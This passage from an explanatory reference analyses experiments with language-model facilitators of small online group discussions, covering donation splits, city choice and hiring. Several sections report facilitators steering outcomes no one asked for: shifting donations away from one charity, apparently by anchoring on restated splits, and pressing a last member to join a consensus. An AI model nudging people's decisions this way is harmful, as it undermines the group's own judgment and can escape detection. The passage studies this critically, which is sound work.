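A single vote can decide one group's election, but a researcher needs many groups to show that a facilitator affected the results. A study could have 250 groups, as many as in the large Lost at Sea experiment. Before each chat, the software would pick one member at random. In 125 groups, a facilitator would have instructions to favour that member, and the other 125 groups would have no facilitator. Without a facilitator, the chosen member should win 25% of the time. How much more often must the chosen member win with a facilitator for the researcher to be likely to detect the difference?

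Studies usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning they would detect a real effect of the given size four times out of five. The following calculation is original to this reference and is not an experimental result.

1. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the measured difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives 80% power.
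2. The standard error depends on both winning rates, so the answer takes some trial and error. Trying 41.4% for the groups with a facilitator gives √(0.25 × 0.75 / 125 + 0.414 × 0.586 / 125) = 0.0587.
3. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.164, or 16.4 percentage points.
4. Adding this to 25% gives 41.4%, which matches the figure in step 2.

So the favoured member's chance of winning must rise from 25% to about 41%. (A slightly different version of the formula gives just under 42%.) That amounts to about 20 extra victories in 125 groups, and even then one study in five would miss the effect. Smaller effects are much harder to detect:

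| Favoured member's true chance of winning | Extra wins in 125 groups | Chance of detection with 125 groups per condition | Groups per condition needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 14% | about 1,250 |
| 33% | 10 | 29% | about 500 |
| 41% | 20 | 80% | about 125 |
| 50% | 31 | 99% | about 55 |

If a facilitator in a workplace tool changed the leader in 10 of every 125 groups, that would be a serious problem, but a study of this size would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. Researchers would need about 1,000 groups, or 4,000 people, for a reasonable chance of detecting it. Participant payments alone would come to about £40,000 at the average in *To Mask or to Mirror*, which was just under £10 per person.

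The calculation also assumes that the researcher knows whom the facilitator favours. A model that has not been told whom to favour might favour the first person to post in one group and the most polite in another. Participants in each of the four seats would still win about a quarter of the elections, and comparing winning rates by seat or gender might show no difference. The researcher would have to guess which characteristic to compare, preferably one fixed before the chat, because the facilitator can affect who sounds polite or confident.

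The researcher also can't compare each member's vote with an earlier one, as is possible with the two charity divisions, because the four are strangers before the chat and have no basis for ranking each other. Members can, however, rate their own willingness to lead both before and after talking. The full rankings contain more information than the winner's name, since a facilitator that moves Carla from third place to second on several ballots affects the rankings even in groups where she loses. But the four ballots can't count as four independent observations, because the members all read the same chat.

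## Dividing a donation budget: steering without a change in agreement

Parisi and colleagues recorded how each person wanted to divide a donation budget among three charities before and after a five-minute discussion. They could measure opinions beforehand because most people can readily say which charity they would give to, whereas strangers about to elect a leader have no opinion of each other before they chat. A language model facilitated most of the discussions. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement among group members, but one charity received a smaller share in the rounds with a facilitator. The study's main measure of agreement cannot detect this kind of shift.

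### The task and the two studies

The study had 879 participants in groups of three, but only 846 different people, because some managed to take part twice, each time in a different group. Each group considered three charities in each of three rounds, covering all nine charities once. The causes ranged from eye care in India to protecting rainforests.

As in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, members entered a private division before and after each chat, here by moving sliders.

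The researchers gave $7,200 to the charities. A group's decision in a round was the average of its members' three final divisions. The researchers ranked the groups by how closely their members agreed and gave higher-ranked groups more weight in the payout. Participants knew this and had to pass a comprehension check on it. Someone who cared about a charity therefore had a reason to settle on a common figure, since holding out for more might reduce the whole group's influence.

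Study 1 had 204 participants and compared three small, fast models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each group had a different model in each round. Study 2 had 675 participants in 225 groups and used only Gemini. Each group had one round with a summarising facilitator, one with a facilitator that followed a list of principles, and one with no facilitator. The order was random in both studies. Study 1 had no control condition, so its results can be used to compare the models with each other, but not with a chat that has no facilitator.

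### What the facilitators were for, and what they could read

In Study 1, a single sentence of instructions about the task told the model to help the group explore how to split the donation and to move the group towards consensus on exact percentages. It did not forbid the model to propose a split itself. In one published chat, when the only thing anyone had written was "hi", GPT-5 mini's first message offered the members three complete splits to pick from, one of them labelled as the choice for urgent need.

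The summarising facilitator in Study 2 had much stricter instructions. It was described as neutral and was to sum up viewpoints, point out tensions and propose next steps, in one to three sentences. It was not to suggest allocations, evaluate ideas, take sides or add arguments. But it was also instructed to move the group towards one specific split, and one of the sample messages proposes testing for a midpoint between the members' views. A midpoint can favour one side. If two members want to give a charity 40% and the third wants to give 10%, the midpoint between the two positions is 25%, which is closer to the third member's view than the three members' average of 30%.

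The principles-based facilitator had a list of six problems to look for, each with a remedy:

| Problem in the chat | Remedy in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Little effort or interest | Prompt members to give brief reasons or values |
| Drifting off topic | Bring the group back to the decision |
| One member stays quiet | Wait, then make room for that member |
| Quick agreement without reasons | Ask for a reason, or check that the agreement is real |
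| Two rival splits | Point out the options in between |
| Members give reasons but ignore each other's | Invite them to respond to each other |

Its instructions barred it from leading, persuading or introducing ideas. They don't mention allocations, but the ban presumably covers them. The facilitators in both studies were instructed to speak rarely and to stay silent when in doubt.

None of the published instructions mentions the budget divisions that members entered privately before the chat. The facilitators may still have received them, because researchers using Deliberate Lab can add such answers to the prompt separately from the instructions.

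The GPT-5 mini chat shows that the models received something besides the published instructions. The instructions refer only to "the three charities", but the model named all three before any member had. The names may have come from the description of the chat stage, which would have given the models no private information. They could also have come from the stage where members entered their first divisions, in which case the models might have received those divisions too.

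The rest of that chat suggests that the model did not have the answers. It kept asking the members to post their percentages, and the splits it gave them were ones they had posted or averages it had calculated from those. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model that has everyone's figures can still ask for them. One complete prompt from the platform's log would show whether the model had the answers.

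### How the consensus score works

The main outcome in both studies is a consensus score from 0 to 100. It is based on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that researchers normally use to check whether several people judge the same material the same way. For one group in one round, the calculation has four steps.

1. For each charity, take the difference between every two members' percentages, square it, and average the results. Then average over the three charities. This is the disagreement between members.
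2. Take all nine percentages in the group, whoever entered them and for whichever charity, and average the squared differences between every two of them. This is the overall spread.
3. Alpha is 1 minus the disagreement divided by the overall spread.
4. The score is (3 × 100 × alpha + 100) / 4, which turns the lowest possible alpha into 0 and the highest into 100.

Suppose Ana and Ben both enter 50/30/20 and Carla enters 40/30/30. For the first charity, the squared differences between pairs of people are 0, 100 and 100, which average 66.7. The average is 0 for the second charity and 66.7 for the third. The disagreement is the mean of these three averages, 44.4. The overall spread of the nine figures is 250, so alpha is 1 − 44.4/250 = 0.82, and the score is 87.

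| Ana | Ben | Carla | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 | 40/30/30 | 87 |
| 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 | 100 |
| 20/30/50 | 20/30/50 | 20/30/50 | 100 |
| 34/33/33 | 33/34/33 | 33/33/34 | 0 |

The second and third groups both score 100, although the first charity gets 50% from one and 20% from the other. The formula uses only the differences between figures, so which charity gets more does not affect the score. A facilitator could persuade every group to switch from 50/30/20 to 20/30/50, moving 30% of the budget from one charity to another, and the average consensus score would not change.

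The last row shows another weakness. No two members differ by more than one percentage point on any charity, yet the group gets the lowest possible score, because the formula compares their disagreement with an overall spread that is just as small. Groups that favour an even split can therefore lose most of their score over a trivial difference. If all three members enter exact thirds, the formula divides zero by zero and needs a special rule. Parisi and colleagues also report simpler measures, such as how far apart the members' figures are and how far each person's figures moved during the chat. These work better for even splits, but they too ignore direction.

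### Agreement hardly changed

The main results of Study 2 are averages per round:

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score before the chat | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Consensus score after the chat | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Gain in consensus | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Share for Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
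| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Messages from the facilitator | 0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality of members' messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| "I am satisfied with the outcome" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

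Members moved closer together in all three kinds of round. Agreement rose most with the summarising facilitator, but the 1.4-point difference from rounds with no facilitator is not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that 225 groups give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three points. The study would probably have detected a larger benefit, but it could have missed a benefit of one or two points.

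Agreement had little room to increase further. The median agreement score after the chat was 100, so in at least half of the rounds the members ended with practically the same split. Parisi and colleagues list this high level of agreement among the limits of their study. Everyone had the same information about the charities and little reason to bargain hard, and the payout rule rewarded agreement even without a facilitator. A facilitator may help more where members have different information or conflicting interests.

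How much the members converged is unclear. A second table in the appendix puts the change in Krippendorff's alpha at 29.2 points without a facilitator, 32.0 with the summarising one and 26.6 with the principles-based one. These figures are about four times as large as those in the first table, although both tables describe the same statistic on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison between facilitators is much the same in both, with the summarising one slightly ahead and no clear difference from the control condition.

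The null result doesn't show whether a facilitator helps a group agree sooner, because the five-minute limit ruled out measuring that. Speeding up agreement may be the most useful thing a facilitator could do in a short meeting. The study also had no groups with a human facilitator. Parisi and colleagues reply that hardly anyone would hire one for a five-minute chat, so the realistic alternative is no facilitator. That's a fair defence for a product decision, but we still don't know whether a person in the same role would also have changed the allocation.

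### One charity received less

Compared with rounds without a facilitator, Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues report that both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001) and call the effect "algorithmic steering". It fits the definition of steering used here because nobody had instructed either facilitator to disfavour the charity.

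The dollar amount was small because the budget was small. Study 2 paid out $6,281, of which Global Fund for Women received $712. About a third of the groups discussed the charity in each kind of round, and each round determined a third of a group's influence on the money. Assuming all groups had equal weight, the two shifts together cost the charity about 1% of the payout, or $65. That is roughly a twelfth of the $777 or so it would otherwise have received. If a city let residents divide a $10 million budget in the same way, a 1% shift would move $100,000.

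This comparison is weaker than the one for agreement. Every group had a round with each facilitator and a round without one, so gains in consensus can be compared across rounds within the same group. But each group discussed Global Fund for Women only once, so the figures for that charity come from different groups, about 75 for each kind of round. The other two charities on the list also varied, and a women's charity may well do better against two environmental charities than against one that houses orphans.

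The comparison also uses only the divisions that members entered after the chat. Random assignment should make the divisions entered before the chat similar on average, but with 75 groups they can differ noticeably by chance. If members in the facilitated rounds had already given the charity two points less before the chat, the facilitator would not have caused that difference. The researchers have the first divisions and could subtract them.

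Parisi and colleagues call the steering result exploratory because they did not plan the analysis before the study and chose the number of groups with the consensus score in mind. That label does not settle whether the result holds after correcting for grouped answers and many comparisons.

They also report a shift in Study 1, where Gemini's groups gave relatively more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW). Every round of Study 1 had a facilitator, so they compared these groups with the unfacilitated rounds of Study 2, which involved different people. The shift is therefore at best a reason to run a proper test.

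### Can repeating a proposal move the money?

Parisi and colleagues propose a mechanism that requires no bias in the model, *anchoring*, which is the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to a number they have recently seen. One member posts an unusual split, and the facilitator repeats it in a summary as neat percentages. The other members have then seen the split twice, the second time from a source that seems neutral. They start from that figure rather than from their own and adjust it too little.

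Suppose Ana and Ben each want to give a charity 40% and Carla wants to give it 10%. On their own, they might settle on the average, 30%. But if the facilitator answers Carla's message with "So we have a proposal of 10%", Ana and Ben may bargain upwards from there and stop at 20%. The group ends in full agreement in both cases, with a score of 100, but the charity gets a third less in the second.

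The payout rule makes a slightly different explanation possible. Members gain influence by entering the same figures, so they need a split that all three can remember and copy. The one the facilitator has just written out is the easiest to use. If so, the repeated split changes what people enter but not what they think the charity deserves. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the task without a reward for agreement. Anchoring should still occur, but members would have little need for a common figure.

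In a published chat from Study 1, Bear, Badger and Alligator were dividing money among WildAid, IFAW and a charity that houses orphans, with Gemini as the facilitator. All three already leaned towards the animal charities. Bear remarked in passing that 50% for each of those would be fine too. Forty seconds later, Gemini turned this into a formal proposal of 50/50/0 and asked whether the group was comfortable with it, though it also invited anyone to argue for a small symbolic share for the orphans.

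Bear agreed within seconds. The facilitator repeated the split and asked the other two. When Badger agreed, it repeated the split again and wrote that the group would have a clear consensus once Alligator confirmed. Alligator did, and the facilitator announced the final decision. The facilitator had stated the split in four messages within 37 seconds. The members spent the remaining time, more than two minutes, congratulating themselves, and nobody reopened the question.

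The facilitator clearly put pressure on Alligator by announcing that one more yes would complete the consensus. But the chat is a poor example of an outlier becoming an anchor, because Bear's figures went in the direction the whole group already favoured. The three seemed happy with the outcome and might have reached 50/50/0 without help. The instructions in Study 1 also didn't forbid the facilitator to suggest a split, so this chat can't show what facilitators did under the stricter instructions in Study 2, where the drop for Global Fund for Women occurred.

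One published chat from Study 2 does involve that charity and the principles-based facilitator. The three members said they had privately given it 60%, 45% and 40%, and the facilitator asked for their reasons. Bear (a different person under the same animal name) then suggested going "equally" but with priority for women and the forest. The facilitator called this an interesting principle and asked the others what they thought of it. An equal division would have given the women's charity less than any of the three had privately chosen, so the facilitator was drawing attention to an idea that could cost the charity money. But it didn't repeat any percentages, and the other two replied that women should come first. The group ran out of time before settling on figures.

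The summarising facilitator doesn't repeat any percentages in its published chat either. It describes three members' proposals by the charity that each put first.

Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts more widely and report that facilitators, especially the summarising one, often restated members' splits. This makes the mechanism plausible, but they don't show that groups gave Global Fund for Women less when the facilitator restated a member's low figure for it than when a member posted a similar figure and the facilitator didn't restate it.

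The results give this explanation only modest support. If restating splits were the main cause, the summarising facilitator should have produced the larger drop, but the principles-based one did, though the gap between 3.8 and 5.5 points may be due to chance. The explanation also doesn't show why the average fell. Unusual splits can be high or low, so restating them would lower the average only if the facilitator repeated the low ones more often or if the low ones influenced participants more.

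Parisi and colleagues also point out that the shifts tended to be larger for charities on which unfacilitated participants disagreed more. Anchoring would produce this pattern, since more disagreement means more outliers to repeat, but so would chance. Averages vary more from sample to sample when individual answers are widely spread, so the most disputed charities would show the largest differences even if the facilitators had no effect.

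The principles-based facilitator's questions are another possible cause. It most often diagnosed a group as agreeing without giving reasons, and it usually responded by checking whether the agreement was real. If members had put a popular cause first without much thought, being asked to justify it might have made them more cautious. This is speculation, but a researcher could test it alongside anchoring by having one facilitator ask questions without repeating a split, and another repeat splits without asking for reasons.

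### Feeling included and being included

Neither facilitator changed the balance between speakers much. The inequality figure in the table is the variance in the number of messages each member posted. A variance of 2.2 means that members typically differed from their group's average by about one and a half messages. The variance was slightly higher with the summarising facilitator and slightly lower with the principles-based one, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Members also wrote one fewer message per round when a facilitator was present, which by itself tends to reduce the variance a little.

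The principles-based facilitator diagnosed uneven participation 277 times, and in 251 of these cases it chose inviting a quiet member as the remedy. But many of these invitations probably never reached the chat, because the model recorded a diagnosis whether or not it then posted a message. It made nearly 1,700 diagnoses of all kinds, while an average of 3.9 messages per round comes to only about 880 messages in total. Five minutes also leaves a quiet member little time to catch up, especially if the facilitator has to wait before it can tell who is quiet.

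The summarising facilitator wrote 59% of all the words in its rounds. In Study 1, which did not limit the models to three sentences per message, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote more than 80%.

Many participants nevertheless described the facilitators as inclusive. Parisi and colleagues sorted participants' written explanations of their preferences by theme, and found inclusivity 90 times among those who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 times among those who preferred the principles-based one. One participant wrote that the facilitator had "made sure everyone was heard". People who preferred the round without a facilitator said that their group already agreed or that the facilitator interrupted the conversation, and none of them mentioned inclusion.

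Inclusivity, which the paper's abstract calls the primary reason for preferring a facilitator, ranks first only when the results for the two facilitators are combined. Participants who preferred the summarising facilitator praised its recaps and coordination (141 mentions) more often than its inclusivity, and those who preferred the principles-based one more often praised its questions (134). In both cases, the most common reason was that the facilitator did the job it had been given.

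Parisi and colleagues report a significant preference for facilitated rounds. But participants in Study 2 had two facilitated rounds and only one without a facilitator, so a favourite picked at random would be a facilitated round two times out of three. The theme counts include 239 mentions of the group's existing agreement by people who preferred no facilitator. If each mention came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred the round without a facilitator, about what random choice would give. Either the counts include several mentions per person, or the preference for facilitation was weaker than the paper's wording implies.

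People who had said beforehand that they cared how the money was allocated were less likely to choose the round without a facilitator (a correlation of −0.32) and somewhat more likely to choose the principles-based round (0.22).

Parisi and colleagues also say that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which facilitators steered the outcome, but none of the survey questions they publish is about trust. Greater trust would be worrying, since people who trust a process have less reason to check it. The questions closest to trust are about whether participants felt heard, were satisfied with the outcome, thought the group had worked together effectively, and were comfortable with the facilitator. The last question doesn't apply to a round without a facilitator.

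On the questions that allow a comparison, ratings were no better in the facilitated rounds. "I felt heard and understood" averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. Ratings for working together effectively were the same in every round, and satisfaction was 4.5 throughout. A difference of 0.1 between rounded averages is too small to show that facilitators made people feel less heard, and these results give no evidence that facilitators made people feel more heard or increased trust.

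The ratings and the stated preferences can both be accurate. Participants rated each round as soon as it ended, and most were satisfied, so an average of 4.5 left hardly any room for improvement. At the end of the study they compared three rounds side by side, and a fairly small advantage is enough to make one the favourite. They may also have liked the novelty of a facilitator, as Parisi and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence indicates a preference for having a facilitator and a belief among some participants that it had included everyone.

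In Study 1, participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least of the three facilitators. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for making the discussion more productive, compared with 4.1 for Gemini and 4.2 for GPT-5 mini. Haiku posted two messages per round, while the other two posted five or six. Members of its groups wrote more messages themselves and rated feeling heard at 4.3, slightly above the 4.1 in the other groups. These results are some evidence against choosing a facilitator by asking participants which one they liked.

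## Choosing a city and hiring a candidate: facilitators that do not know the right answer

Nobody can say whether Global Fund for Women's smaller share was a mistake, because there is no correct way to divide money among charities. A hidden-profile task has a best option, so researchers can check whether a facilitator helped the group find it. Two large experiments have tested this with facilitators that did not know the best option. In the study by Alsobay and colleagues, the model got groups to share more facts, but they chose no better than groups without it. In the study by Córdova and colleagues, many more groups settled on the right candidate when they had a facilitator, but most of that gain may come from groups agreeing more often rather than choosing better.

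### Five people choose a city

Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to pick the host of an international sporting event from three invented cities, Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio. Ten facts described each city. Some were advantages, such as friendly residents, some were drawbacks, such as high humidity, and some were irrelevant, such as a renowned pastry bakery. Each member received 14 or 15 of the 30 facts. The software blocked copying and pasting, so members had to decide which facts were worth typing into the chat.

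The researchers scored each city by adding a point for every advantage and subtracting one for every drawback:

| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Any one member's sheet | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Eldoron wins easily on all the facts, but every member starts out favouring Myloria.

After a minute of introductions, the groups had exactly ten minutes to decide. Chance put each of them in one of four conditions:

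- No facilitator (70 groups).
- A one-time message (71 groups). The empty chat window showed a reminder that people may have different information and should share it. The reminder scrolled out of view as the discussion went on.
- A human facilitator (70 groups). This was an ordinary sixth participant, as when a committee asks one of its members to run the meeting.
- A language model, GPT-4o in its version of August 2024 (70 groups).

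The human and model facilitators had the same instructions: make sure that everyone had a say and shared what they knew, and keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. The model posted every 90 seconds, up to six times, and skipped its turn if nobody had written anything since its last message. It also answered whenever a member tagged it, which happened 114 times in all.

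### More facts, from people who would have said little

| | No facilitator | One-time message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | – | +1.3 | +0.4 | +2.9 |
| Groups in which every member shared at least one fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Groups that would have chosen Eldoron by scoring the facts they mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

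Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. They also mentioned significantly more than groups with the reminder or a human facilitator, neither of which differed significantly from groups without a facilitator. The reminder's effect was fairly close to significant (p = 0.07). If the estimated effect is about right, this free, one-sentence reminder increased the number of facts mentioned by almost half as much as GPT-4o did.

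Alsobay and colleagues used a separate GPT-4o call to list the facts in each transcript. Its lists matched a human coder's exactly for 95% of 272 test messages, and its mistakes would presumably affect all four conditions alike.

The groups sent about the same number of messages in every condition, so those with GPT-4o shared more facts per message. The extra facts came at least partly from the least active members. The person who contributed the fewest new facts added 0.4 more on average with GPT-4o, while the top contributor added about the same number.

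Public pressure probably contributed to this. GPT-4o addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, and at least once in every group, with lines such as "Red, we haven't heard from you" (the members had colours for names). Human facilitators did so in 25% of their messages, and nearly a quarter of the facilitators never did. A volunteer may well find it awkward to single out a stranger for being quiet. GPT-4o also took up far more of the chat window. In ten minutes it sent about seven messages of 79 words each, while the human facilitators averaged nine messages of nine words.

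Participants rated GPT-4o above the human facilitators for drawing out information (by 0.4 on a five-point scale) and for summarising (by 0.6), but they found it more distracting (by 0.4). One participant wrote that "it reminded me to start sharing more", while another felt "a bit pressured". Ratings of the workload and of the group did not differ between the conditions.

When asked which kind of facilitation they would want next time, most participants chose the kind they had just had, partly because it was familiar. Those who had worked with GPT-4o were also open to a human, but those who had worked with a human were less willing to try an AI.

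The comparison doesn't show how GPT-4o would do against a professional facilitator, because the human facilitators were paid survey-takers with a paragraph of instructions, who had to read and type while five strangers were chatting. Córdova and colleagues cite the experiment as finding no significant difference between a model and participants who act as facilitators. That is true of the cities the groups chose, but not of the number of facts they shared, which was higher by about two and a half in GPT-4o's groups.

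### Why three more facts did not change the choice

Groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without a facilitator. Neither this difference nor any other in that row is significant. The published percentages imply a confidence interval for the difference from about 23 points worse to 6 points better with GPT-4o, so this facilitator is unlikely to improve results on this task by more than a few points.

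The last row of the table helps explain the result. If every group had scored the facts that came up in its own chat and picked the highest-scoring city, 60% of groups without a facilitator and 63% of groups with GPT-4o would have chosen Eldoron. The three extra facts hardly changed which city was ahead, so even groups that scored them perfectly would have gained almost nothing from them. They may have been the wrong facts, or there may have been too few of them.

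Groups also often failed to choose Eldoron after mentioning enough facts to put it ahead. Even without a facilitator, about twice as many groups mentioned enough as chose it. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that a point in Myloria's score was related to the choice 86% more strongly than a point in Eldoron's. Everyone had arrived favouring Myloria, and people tend to give more weight to facts that support what they already think. The researchers consider this a likely reason for the difference, but their design can't confirm it.

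These groups were not necessarily irrational. Participants had to choose by "reasonable criteria" and weren't told that every fact was worth one point, so a group that worried more about traffic than nightlife didn't make an error. Alsobay and colleagues therefore treat the score as a benchmark. But they also cite a review of earlier studies, which found that groups chose the intended option much more often when every member had all the facts from the start.

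GPT-4o had instructions to keep a scoreboard, so some of its summaries should have listed more advantages for Eldoron than for Myloria. It remains to be checked whether the groups saw such lists and chose Myloria anyway, or whether the model's lists also put Myloria ahead. The researchers have published every request to the model and every response, so anyone could find out.

### Three people hire a professor

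Córdova and colleagues ran their experiment with 414 participants in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose one of three candidates, A, B or C, for a faculty job. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the right candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. Participants had to show that they understood this rule before they could continue.

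If the three members are Ana, Ben and Carla, the exceptional ratings are spread like this:

| On whose sheet | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Citations | Publications | Editorial work, conferences |
| Only Ana's | Mentorship, teaching | – | – |
| Only Ben's | – | Funding, interdisciplinarity | – |
| Only Carla's | Collaborations | – | Research coverage |
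| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Ana starts out favouring A, Ben favours B and Carla favours C. Ana is right from the beginning, but her grounds are no better than Ben's or Carla's. A's lead is also small. If Carla never mentions A's collaborations but the members share everything else, all three candidates tie at three.

Each member made an initial choice, joined a chat of at least five minutes and then voted privately. Each received $2.80, plus $1.50 if all three voted for the right candidate. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one shared facilitator, and a third had a private facilitator for each member.

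The facilitators could send three kinds of message: a summary, a nudge to someone who had contributed little, and a devil's-advocate message that argues against the group's current favourite. Two calls to GPT-5 decided what to send and when:

1. Every ten seconds, the software checks the chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, the first call rates each of the three kinds of message from 0 to 100 by how much it would help at that moment.
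3. If the highest rating is above 70, the second call writes a message of that kind, in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the facilitator stays silent.
4. If anyone has posted in the meantime, the software throws the message away and starts again with the new transcript.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all write "C sounds good" within a few lines and nobody objects. Under the first call's instructions, quick agreement is a reason to send a devil's-advocate message, so that option might be rated 85, a summary 40 and a nudge 30. The second call then writes a case for A or B. The instructions also lower the rating of any kind of message the facilitator has sent recently, which should keep it from arguing with the group at every turn.

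The last step keeps the facilitator from posting an outdated message. GPT-4o in the city study had no such check.

The shared facilitator had a list of the attributes on each member's sheet, but not the ratings. A private facilitator had this list only for the member it was helping. Both kinds had instructions never to mention which information was private, so they couldn't tell Carla that she was the only one who knew about collaborations.

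The summary template lists and counts each candidate's exceptional ratings so far. Everyone knows that the candidate with the most wins, so the summary is a running score, even though the model doesn't know the final one. This should help a group that has shared nearly everything, but it could mislead a group early on. If only the facts on everyone's sheet have come up, an accurate summary gives candidate C two exceptional ratings and the others one each, so a facilitator that doesn't know the right answer would show a wrong candidate in the lead.

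### More correct groups

| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose A | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private facts about A that came up, on average | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Messages agreeing with a choice, compared with no facilitator | – | +57% | +59% |
| Participants who saw a summary | – | 98% | 100% |
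| Participants who saw a devil's-advocate message | – | 56% | 76% |
| Participants who saw a nudge | – | 22% | 59% |

Both kinds of facilitator raised the share of groups that chose correctly by 24 percentage points compared with groups without a facilitator (p = 0.022 for each). Only the shared facilitator significantly increased the number of private facts about A that came up. Groups with private facilitators repeated the facts on everyone's sheet about half as often as unfacilitated groups did, after adjustment for the number of messages and the number of attributes discussed.

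Members of facilitated groups also wrote many more of what Córdova and colleagues call consensus messages, such as "I can agree with A too". With a shared facilitator, they wrote 54% more messages about how to reach a decision ("so who shall we choose?") and made 35% fewer vague claims such as "Candidate C has the most exceptionals". The groups spent more of the chat on reaching a decision but didn't write more overall.

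### How much of the gain could be agreement?

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A. Two votes for A and one for B counted as a failure, just like three votes for B. This matches the bonus rule, so it fairly measures what the participants were trying to achieve. But a facilitator can also raise "accuracy" by persuading the one dissenter in a group whose majority was already right.

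Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote (unanimous groups divided by split groups) were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as without any, and 4.75 times as high with a shared one. Córdova and colleagues don't print the underlying counts, but one can work them out. If 23 of the 46 unfacilitated groups were unanimous, their odds were 23/23, or 1. The published ratios then match 37 unanimous and 9 split groups with private facilitators (37/9 = 4.11), and 38 unanimous and 8 split groups with a shared one (38/8 = 4.75). These counts also fit the published confidence intervals.

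| Groups, out of 46 | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for B or C | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Majority for A, lowest possible number | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Majority for A, highest possible number | 38 | 35 | 34 |

Without a facilitator, 50% of groups were unanimous, compared with 80% with private facilitators and 83% with a shared one. Among unanimous groups, the share that chose A, the right answer, rose only slightly, from 65% without a facilitator to 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one.

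How many correct groups would we expect if facilitators made groups agree more often but did not change how often unanimous groups were right?

1. Without a facilitator, 15 of 23 unanimous groups were right, which is 65.2%.
2. At that rate, 37 unanimous groups would include 24.1 correct ones, and 38 would include 24.8.
3. That is 9.1 and 9.8 more than the 15 correct groups without a facilitator.
4. The actual gain was 11 groups in each condition, so more frequent agreement could account for 83% of it with private facilitators and 89% with a shared one.

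This calculation doesn't prove that the facilitators merely made people agree. The 65% comes from groups that agreed without help, and those that needed help may have been different. If a facilitator had pushed groups to agree on a randomly chosen candidate, only about five of the 14 or 15 additional unanimous groups would have been right. The net gain was 11 correct groups, so the agreement was not arbitrary. Something in those discussions favoured A, but it may also have been present in the unfacilitated groups without persuading the last member.

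Whether the facilitators improved the choice itself depends on how members voted in the 23 groups that split without a facilitator. If all 23 had two votes for A, a majority vote would have been right in 38 groups, more than the facilitated groups could have reached. If none did, a majority vote would have been right in only 15, and the facilitators did improve the choice. The published results are compatible with both extremes. The researchers have every member's vote, so they could quickly settle the question by counting the majority in each group.

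Another of their analyses gives some support to the agreement explanation. For each member, they determined which candidate had the most exceptional ratings, counting the member's own sheet and everything mentioned in the chat. At least two members could see that A was ahead in 18 of the unfacilitated groups, 23 of the groups with a shared facilitator, and only 13 of the groups with private facilitators. Yet the private-facilitator condition had 11 more correct groups than the unfacilitated condition, which is hard to explain mainly by the spread of knowledge about A's strengths.

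Córdova and colleagues suggest instead that private facilitators were better at turning limited knowledge into a correct vote, but their counts show little difference between private and shared facilitators. Where at least one member could see that A was ahead, 23 of 40 groups with private facilitators chose A, compared with 23 of 41 with a shared facilitator and 14 of 38 with none.

Helping people to agree is still useful. Half of the unfacilitated groups lost their chance of a bonus because they split, and failing to decide is a problem for real committees too. But the number of groups that agreed on a wrong candidate also rose, from 8 without a facilitator to 11 and 12 in the facilitated conditions. That increase could easily be chance, but if it is real, it matters outside the laboratory, because a 2–1 vote at least shows a hiring committee that somebody has doubts.

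The researchers excluded 48 of the 186 groups they started with. In 42 of these, nearly a quarter of all the groups, someone had failed to cast a final vote. They don't report how the exclusions were spread across the conditions. If facilitators annoyed people in badly divided groups into leaving, the remaining facilitated groups would look more agreeable than they should. Alsobay and colleagues do report losses by condition. They lost seven groups in each condition except the human one, where they lost 15.

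### Private advice and shared advice

Private and shared facilitators produced the same number of correct groups. But with only 46 groups for each kind of facilitator, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points, so one kind could still be considerably better than the other.

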